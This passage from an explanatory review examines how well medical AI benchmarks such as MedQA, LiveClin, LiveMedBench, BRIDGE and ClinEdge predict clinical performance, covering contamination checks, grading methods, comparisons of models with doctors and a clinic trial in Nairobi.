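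*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) made clinically meaningful edits to exam questions and tested whether the written reasoning of 14 models, including GPT-4o, reflected the changes. For 72.9% of the edits, the reasoning did not reflect the change and the answer stayed the same. Two clinicians found the original answer still defensible after 98.5% of these edits, so keeping it was usually not a mistake. It is more worrying that corrupting the written reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged. If the steps do not determine the answer, a sensible explanation is poor evidence that the model worked the case out.

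Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer choices altogether. Twelve models answered 2,576 questions from MedQA and two other sets, and their mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Every model lost roughly 24 points or more. The two that lost the most, at 40.0 and 37.6 points, were versions of MedGemma, which Google built for medicine. Removing the choices also widened the average gap between each developer's smaller and larger models from 10.1 points to 13.4. A hospital that needs a small model it can run on its own computers could therefore overestimate that model if it relied on multiple-choice scores.

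The 31-point loss probably overstates what the models don't know. Nananukul and Kejriwal kept every question, including some that make little sense without their options. One asks for "the true statement" about a particular baby tooth, but many statements about it are true. The automatic grader, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each reply with the answer key, so a correct statement that was not among the original options would get no credit. An outside expert agreed with 49 of the 50 grading decisions they reviewed, but their field was veterinary medicine.

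Lasik and colleagues avoided part of this problem by removing the answer choices only from questions that make sense without them. Qwen3.5-122B, again their best model, averaged 63% on these questions across seven sets of exams. The grading is uncertain here too, because the automatic grader accepted 270 of the 743 answers that medical experts also reviewed, while the experts accepted 220.

Nananukul and Kejriwal also looked for signs of memorization by showing each model only the answer choices and asking it to write the question, much as software researchers check whether a model can recover a known bug fix from memory. The grader accepted any question that tested the same knowledge as the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of the questions and GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9%. The accepted versions contained on average only 18.5% of the original's words, so many were probably good guesses,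 since a model can infer a good deal about a patient from a list of four similar diagnoses.

On average, models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others. Some of that gap must come from difficulty, because an easy question is easier both to answer and to reconstruct by guessing. Even if the whole gap came from memory, a 7.4-point advantage on the 26.8% of questions that Qwen 3.7 Plus could reconstruct would add only about 2 points to its overall score. The effect of memory could be larger, since a model may fail to reconstruct a question it has seen. Still, on this evidence, the answer choices contribute much more to a high score than memorized questions do.

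### LiveClin

An altered question still contains most of the original. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by starting from case reports, which are journal articles about individual patients. Its first version uses reports published in the first half of 2025.

A system based on OpenAI's o3 turns each report into a short scenario and three to six multiple-choice questions with ten options each. The questions follow the patient from the first assessment to later treatment, adding new findings, scans and test results. A second AI agent criticizes the questions and sends them back for revision, and a third rejects flawed sets. A team of 239 physicians then reviewed the remaining sets. The final collection has 1,407 cases with 6,605 questions. Wang and colleagues plan to replace all of it every January and July, at an estimated $53,500 per update.

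LiveClin's cases come from real patients but are heavily cleaned up. The doctors who wrote the reports chose what to include, and the AI system then set when each fact would appear. In that respect, LiveClin is more like a series of linked exam questions than a hospital record.

The best of 26 models scored 35.7%. This exaggerates the gap from 95% on MedQA, because a model gets credit for a case only if it answers every question in it correctly, and cases average 4.69 questions. If mistakes are independent, a model that gets 35.7% of cases right answers about 80% of individual questions correctly, because 0.80 to the power of 4.69 is roughly 0.357. By the same calculation, a model that answered 95% of individual questions correctly would get about 79% of cases right. If mistakes cluster in certain cases, the 80% figure is somewhat lower.

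Physicians also found the test hard when Wang and colleagues gave them 100 of the cases under the same rules. Chief physicians, the most senior group, did best, slightly ahead of attending physicians. Only o3 and GPT-5 scored above the attending physicians, by a small margin, and neither matched the chief physicians. Attending physicians therefore probably also completed only about a third of the cases. The standard error on 100 cases is nearly 5 points, so another sample could easily change the order of the top models and the physicians.

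The questions are hard partly by design. In a trial on 200 case reports, Wang and colleagues found that all three older models answered correctly on 38.5% of the questions written by physicians, but on only 5.5% of those from the AI system. o3 helped write and check the questions and then finished near the top, which makes its score harder to trust.

### LiveMedBench

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects new cases every week from four online communities where verified doctors discuss medical questions in English or Chinese. AI agents extract the patient's story, the question and the doctor's advice, then check the advice against guidelines and published research and discard the case if the evidence contradicts the advice. The first version has 2,756 cases, all posted since January 2023.

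Models write free-text answers, and an automatic grader based on GPT-4.1 scores them against a rubric drawn from the doctor's advice. Each item in the rubric adds or subtracts points. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for identifying norovirus and 5 for recommending fluids, and deducts 8 for suggesting antibiotics. An answer that does all three earns 7 of the 15 available points, or 47%.

GPT-5.2 had the highest score among 38 models, at 39.2%, followed by GPT-5.1 at 38.5%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 18.3%. These are average shares of rubric points, so 39.2% does not mean that GPT-5.2 was wrong about most patients. A model gets no points for sound advice that the doctor did not mention. The grader may also favor OpenAI's models, as in the study of Chinese judgments. In a check on 50 cases, the grader's scores had a correlation of 0.54 with physicians' scores, so the ranking of models with similar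 scores is unreliable.

### Before and after the training cutoff

The difference between a model's MedQA score and these scores does not measure contamination alone, because the new tests use different formats, scoring rules and levels of difficulty. Nananukul and Kejriwal also tested models on MedBullets, a set of ordinary practice questions posted online since April 2022, and every model scored 5.5 to 16.2 points lower on it than on MedQA. But Qwen 3.7 Plus could reconstruct 29.4% of the MedBullets questions, slightly more than its overall rate, so the newer questions were probably harder rather than less familiar.

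A better comparison uses one source and one method, and changes only the date the cases were published. A model's training cutoff is the point at which its developers stop collecting training data. Cases published before the cutoff may be in the data, while later ones should not be.

Wang and colleagues tried this with five sets of 200 cases, one for each half-year from early 2023 to early 2025. GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on cases from before its cutoff and almost 10 points lower on cases from after it. The standard error of that difference is about 5 points, and using the best of the earlier scores exaggerates the drop. Physicians did not check these questions either.

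The drops in LiveMedBench are smaller. Of the 38 models, 32 scored lower on cases from after their cutoff (or after their release, if the cutoff was unknown) than on the full set, and the largest drop was 3.99 points. However, the full set includes the newer cases, so these drops understate the gap between older and newer cases. If half the cases came after a model's cutoff, a 4-point drop from the full set would mean an 8-point gap.

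Yan and colleagues take the 32 drops as confirmation of the risk of contamination. But the models answered many of the same cases, so if the recent ones happened to be harder, most models would fall together. LiveClin's monthly checks show that this can happen. All nine models in those checks scored 1.2 to 1.4 points lower on cases from August 2025 than on cases from the first half of the year, although in July they had all scored higher. (It is surprising that models scoring anywhere from 9% to 36% should move by such similar amounts.)

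Comparing models with different cutoffs can help separate the two effects. Here is an example with invented scores.

| Model | Cases from early 2024 | Cases from late 2024 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, cutoff June 2024 | 50 | 41 | 9 |
| B, cutoff December 2024 | 52 | 46 | 6 |

Both models could have seen the early cases, but only B could have seen the late ones. B's 6-point drop suggests that the late cases were harder. If harder cases lowered both models' scores equally, the cutoff would account for the remaining drop in A's score, about 3 points. Wang and colleagues report that the fall was consistent across models, but harder cases would also produce a consistent fall. A fall that came later for models with later cutoffs would be stronger evidence that the cutoff matters.

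Even a drop tied to the cutoff may not come from memorized cases, because a model trained in 2024 has no training data on guidelines from 2025. Yan and colleagues tested this by letting six models look up medical sources while answering cases from January 2026. GPT-5.2 barely improved, from 36.8% to 37.2%, while Qwen3-14B, a small open model, rose from 8.7% to 15.5% and fully recovered its score on the whole dataset. They conclude that missing knowledge causes part of the decline on new cases. But they provided the sources only for the January cases. A small model might improve just as much on older cases if it could look things up, and then the gain would have little to do with how recent the medicine was.

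## Patient records in place of exam questions

LiveClin and LiveMedBench draw on case reports and online consultations, which are written for others to read. A hospital record is a working document, full of abbreviations and results that turn out not to matter. Researchers have built several tests from hospital records, and how far scores fall below exam scores depends a great deal on each test's design.

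### Four causes of abdominal pain

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024), an early test of this kind, used the records of 2,400 patients who came to a Boston emergency department with abdominal pain. Each patient had appendicitis or an inflammation of the gallbladder (cholecystitis), pancreas (pancreatitis) or small pouches in the bowel wall (diverticulitis).

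The model starts with only the history a doctor recorded on admission. It can then request a physical examination, a laboratory test or a scan, and it gets the result if the patient had that test. The model chooses when to stop requesting information and give a diagnosis and a treatment plan. In a second version of the evaluation, it gets all the relevant results at the start and only has to give a diagnosis.

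| Model | Accuracy with all results supplied | Accuracy when the model requests results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% |

Both columns cover the same patients, so the drop of 11 to 13 points is a fairly direct measure of how much missing information reduced these models' performance.

Four hospital doctors diagnosed 80 of the patients after receiving all the results. They were right 88.8% of the time on average, 16 to 25 percentage points above the five models that did the same task. Hager and colleagues mixed in 20 patients with other conditions so the doctors wouldn't notice that the same four diseases kept coming up. The doctors did not do the version of the task that required requesting the results.

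*We Need More Realistic Benchmarks for AI Models in Medicine*, a blog post about the study, reports that doctors scored 89% and the best model 73%, and that the best result dropped to 54.9% when models had to gather the information. These two results come from different models. Clinical Camel, a medical model, scored 73% but has no score for the version that required gathering information, because it could not follow the instructions for requesting tests. OASST scored 54.9% on that version, down from 68%.

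The models often failed to request the right test. OASST requested pancreatic enzymes, a standard blood test for pancreatitis, for only 56.5% of the patients who had the disease, and it correctly diagnosed 44.1% of those patients. The models also misinterpreted test results. When Hager and colleagues gave Llama 2 Chat a laboratory value together with its normal range, it classified only 26.5% of the low values as low. Its accuracy on pancreatitis was about 22 points higher when it was given the laboratory results without the scans and the physical examination. Changing the order of the same results moved its accuracy on that disease by up to 18 points.

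Hager and colleagues contrast these failures with the high scores of language models on licensing exams, but the five models they tested were all versions of Llama 2, which scored only 58.4% on MedQA. They could not test GPT-4, which scored 90.2%, because the hospital's data agreement prohibits sending records to outside companies. The study therefore shows that models with mediocre exam scores were poor at diagnosis, but not how a model with a top score would have done.

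The cases are real, but Hager and colleagues cleaned them up. They removed patients whose history already named the disease and patients who had more than one of the four diseases. They kept only the first result of each laboratory test. They cut the radiologists' conclusions, which often contained the diagnosis, but kept the descriptions. For 83% of the patients with appendicitis, a radiologist had written that the appendix was dilated, enlarged or filled with fluid. Much of the expert work was therefore done before the model started, and the model never had to question a patient.

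### Newer models at the same hospital

Models have improved a great deal on these records since 2024. The agent in *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requested its own tests and diagnosed 90.4% of the same 80 patients correctly. The doctors scored 88.8%, a difference of about one patient. The agent could also consult notes it had made on the other patients in the dataset, more than 2,000 people who each had one of the same four diseases. On a separate set of 400 patients, most of its gain over the original set-up disappeared without those notes. A doctor who had just worked through 2,000 such cases and knew the answer was always one of four diseases would probably also do better.

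*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) widened the test to 12 diseases and 546 admissions at the same hospital. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 91.7% of cases, and between 91% and 99% on each of the four original diseases. It did much worse on pneumonia (53.3%, with only 21 patients) and bleeding around the brain (40.0%, with only 7). In an earlier study, four doctors correctly diagnosed 77.6% of 290 admissions from an overlapping set.

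Bao and colleagues' own system, Decision2Care, diagnosed 86.5% of cases correctly. It gives a probability for every option at each step instead of writing text, and it runs in seconds, so the researchers could repeat a case with one result removed. It reached the correct diagnosis in 59.3% of cases from the admission history alone, and the examinations and tests it requested added the other 27 percentage points.

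The system's accuracy on pancreatitis fell by 54 points without the results of the two pancreatic enzyme tests, which OASST had often failed to request. Removing the scan reports or the routine blood tests made no difference.

These tests take the diagnosis in the hospital's record as the right answer, which creates a grading problem that exams do not have. Over five runs, Decision2Care gave 144 wrong answers for patients with cholecystitis, and 103 of those answers were gallstones without inflammation. The distinction affects treatment, so confusing the two is a real error if the record is right. But the record contains one team's judgment, and nobody rechecked it for the test. Contamination is also harder to rule out than it looks, because researchers can get access to these records, and Hager and colleagues worried that some researchers had already pasted them into ChatGPT.

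### BRIDGE and the two headline numbers

Besides using clinical records for diagnosis, hospital staff summarize notes, pick out drugs and symptoms, and assign billing codes. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) assembles 87 tasks of these kinds from 59 existing datasets in nine languages, covering 14 medical specialties. Of these tasks, 68 come from hospital notes and case reports, and the other 19 come from online consultations between patients and doctors. HealthBench, a well-known test of health conversations, uses simulated consultations instead.

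Wu and colleagues, many of them at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, tested 95 models. Their study appeared in a journal in 2026, but they had posted the first version in April 2025 and a revision that October, so the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Mass General Brigham's *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care* reported that the best model scored as high as 92 on standardized medical exams but only 44.8% on the BRIDGE benchmark. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) repeated both figures and concluded that even the best model handled fewer than half of the clinical tasks.

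The scores of 92 and 44.8 come from different models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 92 on US licensing questions in a separate study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 44.8 on BRIDGE. Treating both as one model's scores is a mistake, but it hardly changes the size of the gap, because DeepSeek-R1 scored 44.2 on BRIDGE. The larger problem is that only the 92 is a percentage of correct answers.

BRIDGE scores each kind of task in its own way and then averages the results. Where the model has to choose from a fixed list of labels, the score is accuracy, as on an exam. Where it has to find items in a text, Wu and colleagues use the F1 score:

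F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of the items the model lists that are correct, and R is the share of all the correct items that the model lists. Suppose a note mentions 16 drugs and a model lists 10, 8 of them correct. Then P is 0.8, R is 0.5, and F1 is about 0.62.

For summaries and written answers, the score measures how many words and phrases the model's text shares with a reference text, so a wrong answer can score higher than a correct one. If the reference is "No evidence of acute appendicitis", then "The appendix looks normal" scores zero because it shares no words with it. "Evidence of acute appendicitis" means the opposite of the reference but scores very well because it shares four of the five words.

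The table lists the best score that any model reached on each kind of task when it got instructions but no worked examples.

| Task | Scoring | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether one statement follows from another | Accuracy | 87.6 |
| Sort texts into categories | Accuracy | 70.9 |
| Find and label medical terms | F1 | 49.4 |
| Judge how similar two texts are | Accuracy | 48.5 |
| Summarize | Shared words | 34.7 |
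| Find medical terms with their details, such as severity | F1 | 31.8 |
| Answer questions in writing | Shared words | 18.4 |
| Assign standard medical codes | Accuracy or F1 | 9.9 |

A score of 34.7 for summaries may be respectable, because two good doctors would also phrase a summary differently. Nobody knows what doctors would score on BRIDGE, since Wu and colleagues leave a human comparison to future work. The overall average also depends on the mix of tasks, so the same models would score higher if the benchmark had more sorting and fewer summaries.

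The top row is the closest to an exam, because the model picks from a short list of answers. DeepSeek-R1 had the best score there, at 87.6, close to its 92 on licensing questions. This suggests that the type of task and the scoring account for much of the 48-point difference, but it does not prove that the level gap is small, because the two tasks have different content.

The low score for medical codes is harder to excuse, since a code is either right or wrong. Even with five worked examples, models scored only about 15 on this task. Across the whole benchmark, though, examples helped a lot, raising the scores of 91 of the 95 models and taking the best overall score to 55.5 (Gemini 1.5 Pro). Five randomly chosen examples teach a model very little medicine, but they show it what the data's labelers wanted, so some of the missing points must come from unfamiliar labeling rules. A hospital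 could recover those points by giving the model a few examples of its own.

Contamination seems to have had little effect on the results. To check for this, Wu and colleagues cut off a test text at five different places and asked each model to continue from each one. They flagged the text if the model produced the next five tokens (words or pieces of words) exactly in at least three of the five attempts. Most tasks showed no sign of having been in the training data.

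On BRIDGE, most models with extra medical training did worse than comparable general models. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 29.0, while a medical version of it scored 20.2. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower scores partly to old base models and partly to training that relies too heavily on medical question sets and research papers. Such training can presumably raise a model's MedQA score while making it worse at reading hospital notes. Google's MedGemma was an exception, but its 0.9-point lead over the general model was not statistically significant.

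### Med Evidence Bench

The models in BRIDGE are now old, and its exam figure comes from another study. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, by Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), tested ten systems on three levels of the same benchmark. Most were released between April and August 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. Two of the ten, Baichuan-M4 and OpenEvidence, were built for medicine.

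Med Evidence Bench has 1,536 items in three levels, all in Chinese. The first level has 319 multiple-choice questions about what a named guideline recommends. The second has 852 vignettes, which state the clinical question and supply only the facts needed to answer it. The third has 365 real, anonymized laboratory reports. These include all the irrelevant values and some background, but the model has to identify the problem itself.

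On the two open-ended levels, an automatic grader checks each answer against a rubric that doctors wrote for that item. The score is the share of available points earned, so 6 out of 10 points gives 0.6, but an answer with a serious safety error, such as altering a test value, scores 0.

The models scored between 0.975 and 0.997 on the guideline questions, between 0.292 and 0.658 on the vignettes, and between 0.182 and 0.447 on the laboratory reports. The published scores average about 0.40 for the vignettes and 0.29 for the reports. Most of the drop therefore occurs between the guideline questions and the vignettes, before any real patient data appear, when the model has to write an answer instead of choosing one and the grader starts using a rubric. The average falls another 0.11 from the vignettes to the real reports, although OpenEvidence scored higher on the reports. Zhao and colleagues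 did not match the levels by medical content, so even that 0.11 may not come from the use of real data.

For the laboratory reports, the rubric divides the work into stages, and the scores show where the models lost points.

| Stage | Average score |
|---|---|
| Identify the relevant findings | 0.770 |
| Calculate any index or corrected value that is needed | 0.392 |
| Match the findings to medical evidence | 0.165 |
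| Apply that evidence to the patient | 0.366 |
| Recommend what to do next | 0.160 |

One report comes from a patient with fatty liver disease, and the hidden problem is the risk of liver scarring. The model has to identify the abnormal liver values and recognize that it can calculate FIB-4, an index based on age, platelet count and two liver enzymes. It then has to find the guideline with the right cut-off, assign the patient to a risk group and suggest a suitable next step. An exam question would probably state that the patient has fatty liver disease and ask for the risk group, so the model wouldn't have to identify the liver problem and would have a hint to calculate FIB-4.

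The score of 0.165 for matching evidence understates how well the models used evidence. To earn those points, an answer had to name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, but the prompt only asked for an interpretation of the case. Every model scored higher for applying the evidence than for matching it, so the models often used a rule correctly without citing its source. A doctor checking the answer would want the source, but it is unfair to deduct points for leaving it out when the prompt didn't ask for it.

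But this explains only a small part of the low scores. The evidence-matching stage accounts for about a third of the criteria that can earn points. If all those criteria counted equally, the average across the stages would be about 0.33, and dropping the matching stage would raise it to about 0.40.

The low score for recommendations matters more, because patients would act on the recommendations. The models usually identified what was abnormal but seldom proposed the follow-up the doctors had specified. As in LiveMedBench, some of their other suggestions may have been sound but missing from the rubric. Without scores from practicing doctors, we can't tell how many of these points a competent physician would also have missed.

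The grading looks fairly solid. On 1,296 judgments, the automatic grader agreed with the majority of three doctors slightly better than the doctors agreed with one another, though this check covered only one model's answers and only the laboratory reports. In the study of Chinese court judgments, the grader and the lawyers agreed much less, probably in part because they gave broad marks from 0 to 4, while here each criterion is either met or not. When Zhao and colleagues asked two models to write more, longer answers scored higher, by about 0.058 for every 1,000 characters.

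The guideline questions were useless for ranking the models, because the best and the worst were only seven questions apart. The vignettes were little better, as their rank correlation with the laboratory reports was 0.19, with a 95% interval from −0.51 to 0.73 across ten models. Qwen3.8-Max came third on the vignettes and ninth on the reports. A hospital choosing a model to interpret laboratory results would have learned nothing from the guideline questions and possibly little from the vignettes.

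### Which exam questions predict best

Ten models are too few to settle how well exams rank models. To cover more, Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, collected 702 scores of 85 models from 168 published studies, each of which had compared at least three models on a medical task. They then checked whether the models that did better in these studies also scored higher on well-known question sets.

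MedQA predicted best, with a rank correlation of 0.59. Several medical subjects from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions, followed at 0.54 to 0.56. Questions about research abstracts (0.39) and anatomy (0.30) predicted worst. Broad questions about patients predicted better than narrow tests of knowledge.

More surprisingly, two benchmarks that contain no medicine also correlated with clinical performance. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had a correlation of 0.54, and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, had one of 0.52. If arithmetic scores predict clinical performance nearly as well as a medical licensing exam does, the exam probably predicts it mostly by measuring general ability, which fits Kearns's finding about model size.

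These correlations are also less precise than they look. Studies compared only 3.6 models per task on average. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so Kim and Yoon had to average many rough values. They also used statistical estimates for about 42% of the scores on the medical question sets, because nobody had published those scores. Half of the data came from GPT models, and the search ended in January 2025, so the results are of little help in choosing among current models.

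The main weakness is what Kim and Yoon count as clinical performance. They describe it as performance in real-world settings, but 39% of the scores came from vignettes, 23% from quizzes and 16% from board exams. Two-thirds of the scores came from multiple-choice questions. Patient records have no category of their own, and any that were included would mostly be in the 12% labeled "other". The overall figure of 0.59 therefore largely reflects how well scores on one exam predict scores on other exams and exam-like material.

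The breakdown by source supports this reading. MedQA's correlation was 0.76 with board exams, 0.66 with quizzes and 0.54 with vignettes, and only 0.36 with the "other" group. The type of task made an even larger difference:

| Task | Correlation with MedQA | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.80 | 5 |
| Clinical knowledge | 0.70 | 25 |
| Diagnosis | 0.70 | 26 |
| Answering patients' questions | 0.52 | 7 |
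| Overall management of a patient | 0.48 | 14 |
| Extracting information from clinical text | 0.28 | 13 |

The figure for treatment is based on only five tasks, so treatment may rank first by luck. The low figure for extracting information is more useful, since exam questions barely test this skill. A hospital that wants a model to pull drug doses out of old notes should therefore test it on a sample of those notes and give little weight to its exam score.

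## AI and doctors on the same emergency cases, and AI in live clinics

Most tests built from patient records do not show how well doctors would do on the same task. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors and models on the same records from a Boston emergency department. OpenAI's o1 diagnosed the patients more accurately than either of the two doctors. This is the best evidence so far that the ability behind high exam scores carries over to real cases. Because o1 dates from December 2024, newer models may do better.

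### Second opinions in Boston

The study's earlier version, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), describes the method in detail. Over two weeks, the researchers randomly selected 80 patients who were admitted from the emergency department to a general medical ward or the medical intensive care unit. The published analysis covers 76 of them. Their records are private, so the model is unlikely to have seen them in training.

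The researchers copied text from each record at three points in the patient's care:

- Triage: a nurse's note with the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs.
- Emergency evaluation: the emergency doctor's history, examination and reasoning, with laboratory results and imaging reports.
- Admission: the history, examination, assessment and plan from the team that took over.

At each point, o1, the older GPT-4o and two attending physicians (fully qualified specialists, here in internal medicine) each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other attending physicians had already read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, to settle the final diagnosis. They then scored every list from 0 to 5 without knowing who had written it. Software had put the lists into a common format and spelled out abbreviations so that style would not reveal the source. This seems to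 have worked. When the researchers asked the graders to guess who had written each list, one answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%.

The table shows how often a list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it, with the number of patients out of 76 in brackets.

| Point in care | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (51) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
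| Emergency evaluation | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

At triage, o1 was right about 9 more patients than one doctor and 13 more than the other. By admission, its lead over the better doctor had fallen to 2 patients. Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences only at the first two points. The scoring also required a lot of judgment, since the two graders gave the same score to only 54% of the lists before they discussed their disagreements.

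At triage, o1 scored 67%, while leading models score above 90% on licensing exams. Much of this gap comes from how little anyone can know about a patient at triage, since the two doctors, who had also passed their licensing exams, scored 55% and 50%. The gap alone is therefore not good evidence that exam ability failed to carry over.

On several sets of vignettes in the same study, a preview version of o1 beat doctors by much more. On five vignettes about how to manage a patient, its median score was 89%, while doctors with their usual reference sources had scored 34% in an earlier study. AI also outscored doctors on real patients, but by only 3 to 20 points. The scores measure different things, so the two leads are only roughly comparable. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter by allenlimd responding to the study, argues that the 55-point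 gap on the management vignettes is not clear evidence that the model is better. On a rubric, a model that writes everything down can gain an advantage over a doctor who leaves out the obvious. The emergency experiment limited this advantage by capping each list at five diagnoses, although a model that always lists five would still have an advantage over a doctor who lists two.

### Who gathered the facts

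Before o1 read anything, a nurse had asked the patient what was wrong and decided what to write down. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, object that this is the hard part of triage, because a patient may not know which details matter. They accept that models have the medical knowledge but see no evidence that a model could safely assess patients on its own.

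The triage record included a presumptive diagnosis, and the admission notes included the treating team's assessment. Some of o1's improvement from 67% to 82% may therefore come from reading other doctors' conclusions.

The two doctors in the comparison read the same notes as o1, so the notes alone cannot explain its lead. Brodeur and colleagues warn about cases that clinicians had "cleaned up", referring to existing benchmarks, including several of the vignette sets in the study. Sivanathan and colleagues quote this warning as if it described the emergency cases, but the text of those cases came straight from the hospital's records.

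The comparison was not entirely even, though both sides read the same text. Doctors are used to seeing the patient, so working only from notes puts them at a disadvantage that a text model doesn't have. The experiment shows that o1 was more likely than two internists to include the right diagnosis among its first five when all three read the written record of a patient sick enough to be admitted. It did not compare o1 with the doctors who treated these patients, or with emergency physicians. Two doctors are also a small sample, and their scores differed by as much as 9 points, so a third might have matched o1.

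Listing diagnoses is also only part of an emergency doctor's job. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency doctors mostly have to decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do right away. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, criticized the press release for claiming that the model had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions". For such decisions, the most important diagnoses are often the dangerous ones that a doctor must not miss. On a set of virtual patients, the preview version of o1 typically listed 92% of these, which was not significantly better than GPT-4, attending physicians or doctors in training. The word "superhuman", which was in the title of the earlier version, does not appear in the published one.

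### Cases chosen to be hard

A test published in October 2026 seems to show the opposite. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems 32 real cases, mostly in orthopedics. The systems included ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, all newer than o1. The two best, Microsoft Copilot and the open model Sarvam 105B, each passed 8 of the 32. All seven failed the same 11 cases.

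One of those eleven was a 73-year-old woman who had fallen three years after a knee replacement and now had a painful, swollen knee. Most of the systems diagnosed a fracture next to the implant, but working from the same x-ray, some placed it in the thigh bone and others in the shin bone. Two recommended replacing the implant, which the grader considered completely unnecessary.

Nearly all the ClinEdge cases required the system to read an x-ray or other image, whereas o1 in the Boston study read only text, including radiologists' reports. The two studies also chose cases differently. Brodeur and colleagues drew patients at random in Boston, so o1's score estimates how it would do on other patients admitted from that emergency department. ClinEdge included only cases with a feature that experts expected to defeat pattern matching, such as an easily overlooked second fracture or a history that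 conflicts with the image.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a system is right about 95% of ordinary cases and 25% of hard ones, and h is the share of hard cases in a test. Its expected score is then:

score = 0.25h + 0.95(1 − h)

If 5% of a clinic's patients are hard cases, the system scores about 92% on a random sample of patients. If 20% are hard, it scores 81%, and on a test made up only of hard cases it scores 25%. All three scores are correct. Estimating the system's error rate in a clinic from its score on hard cases would require knowing how common such cases are and how it does on the rest, and ClinEdge measures neither. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their failure rates as everyday error rates.

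A random sample has the opposite weakness, because a group of 76 patients may include only a few with a rare and dangerous condition. A system could miss all of them and still score well, so a hospital would want both kinds of test.

The score of 8 out of 32 is also imprecise. The standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 32), or about 7.7 percentage points, which gives a rough 95% interval of 10% to 40%. For such a small test, statisticians prefer the Wilson interval:

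(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.25, n = 32 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval runs from 13% to 42%. It is probably too narrow, because six of the scenarios appear twice, once as a multiple-choice question and once as an open question, which leaves 26 different scenarios. The interval also covers only chance variation among cases that these experts might have picked, and does not measure how the systems would do with ordinary patients. The best system passed 8 cases and the two lowest-scoring systems passed 5 each, which is too small a difference to show that the best system is better than the worst.

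No doctors took the test, so we don't know how hard the cases are for people. Sharma and colleagues write that a surgeon in training should be able to handle them, but they did not check. The answer key favors doctors because it counts whatever the treating team found and did as correct. Some of the wrong options in the multiple-choice questions came from the systems' own answers to the open questions, so the systems were unusually likely to choose them. All seven systems passed an open question about a neck problem, but only one passed the multiple-choice version. The researchers may offer testing on their unpublished cases as a service to AI developers, which gives them some interest in a test that leading models fail.

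All seven systems failed on 11 of the 32 cases. If each system's failures had fallen at random, all seven would have failed on only about 6. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice questions, most of the systems also chose the same wrong answer. A patient who checks one chatbot's answer against another's may therefore get the same wrong answer from both.

### An assistant in Nairobi

Neither test shows what happens when a doctor uses a model while treating patients. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried this on a large scale. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a one-year supervised internship.

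Penda's assistant, AI Consult, ran on GPT-4o in the studies below. It checks the notes in the background as the clinical officer types, but the officer makes every decision. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow one offers advice that the officer can open or ignore, and a red one opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in which a clinical officer named Njeri listened to an infant's heart and heard a whoosh, a possible sign of a heart defect. A specialist later confirmed the diagnosis. Njeri said she would have missed it "on any other day" and credited the AI assistant. GPT-4o cannot physically examine a child, so any benefit depends on someone like Njeri doing so and recognizing the sound.

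Test scores gave reason to expect a large benefit. GPT-4, an earlier model, had scored 90.2% on MedQA. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), experts gave GPT-4o an average of 4.48 out of 5 for its answers to questions from Rwandan community health workers. *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes* (Mwaniki and colleagues, 2025) compared five other models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, with Kenyan clinicians on 507 vignettes. Doctors who did not know the source of each answer rated the models between 4.25 and 4.73 for expert knowledge and the clinicians 2.76.

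*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given about half of its clinical officers access to the AI assistant. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which officers had used it. The table shows how often they found a clinically meaningful error after the first month, with rates calculated from the relative reductions and the number of visits per error avoided.

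| Part of the visit | Errors without the assistant | Errors with the assistant | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

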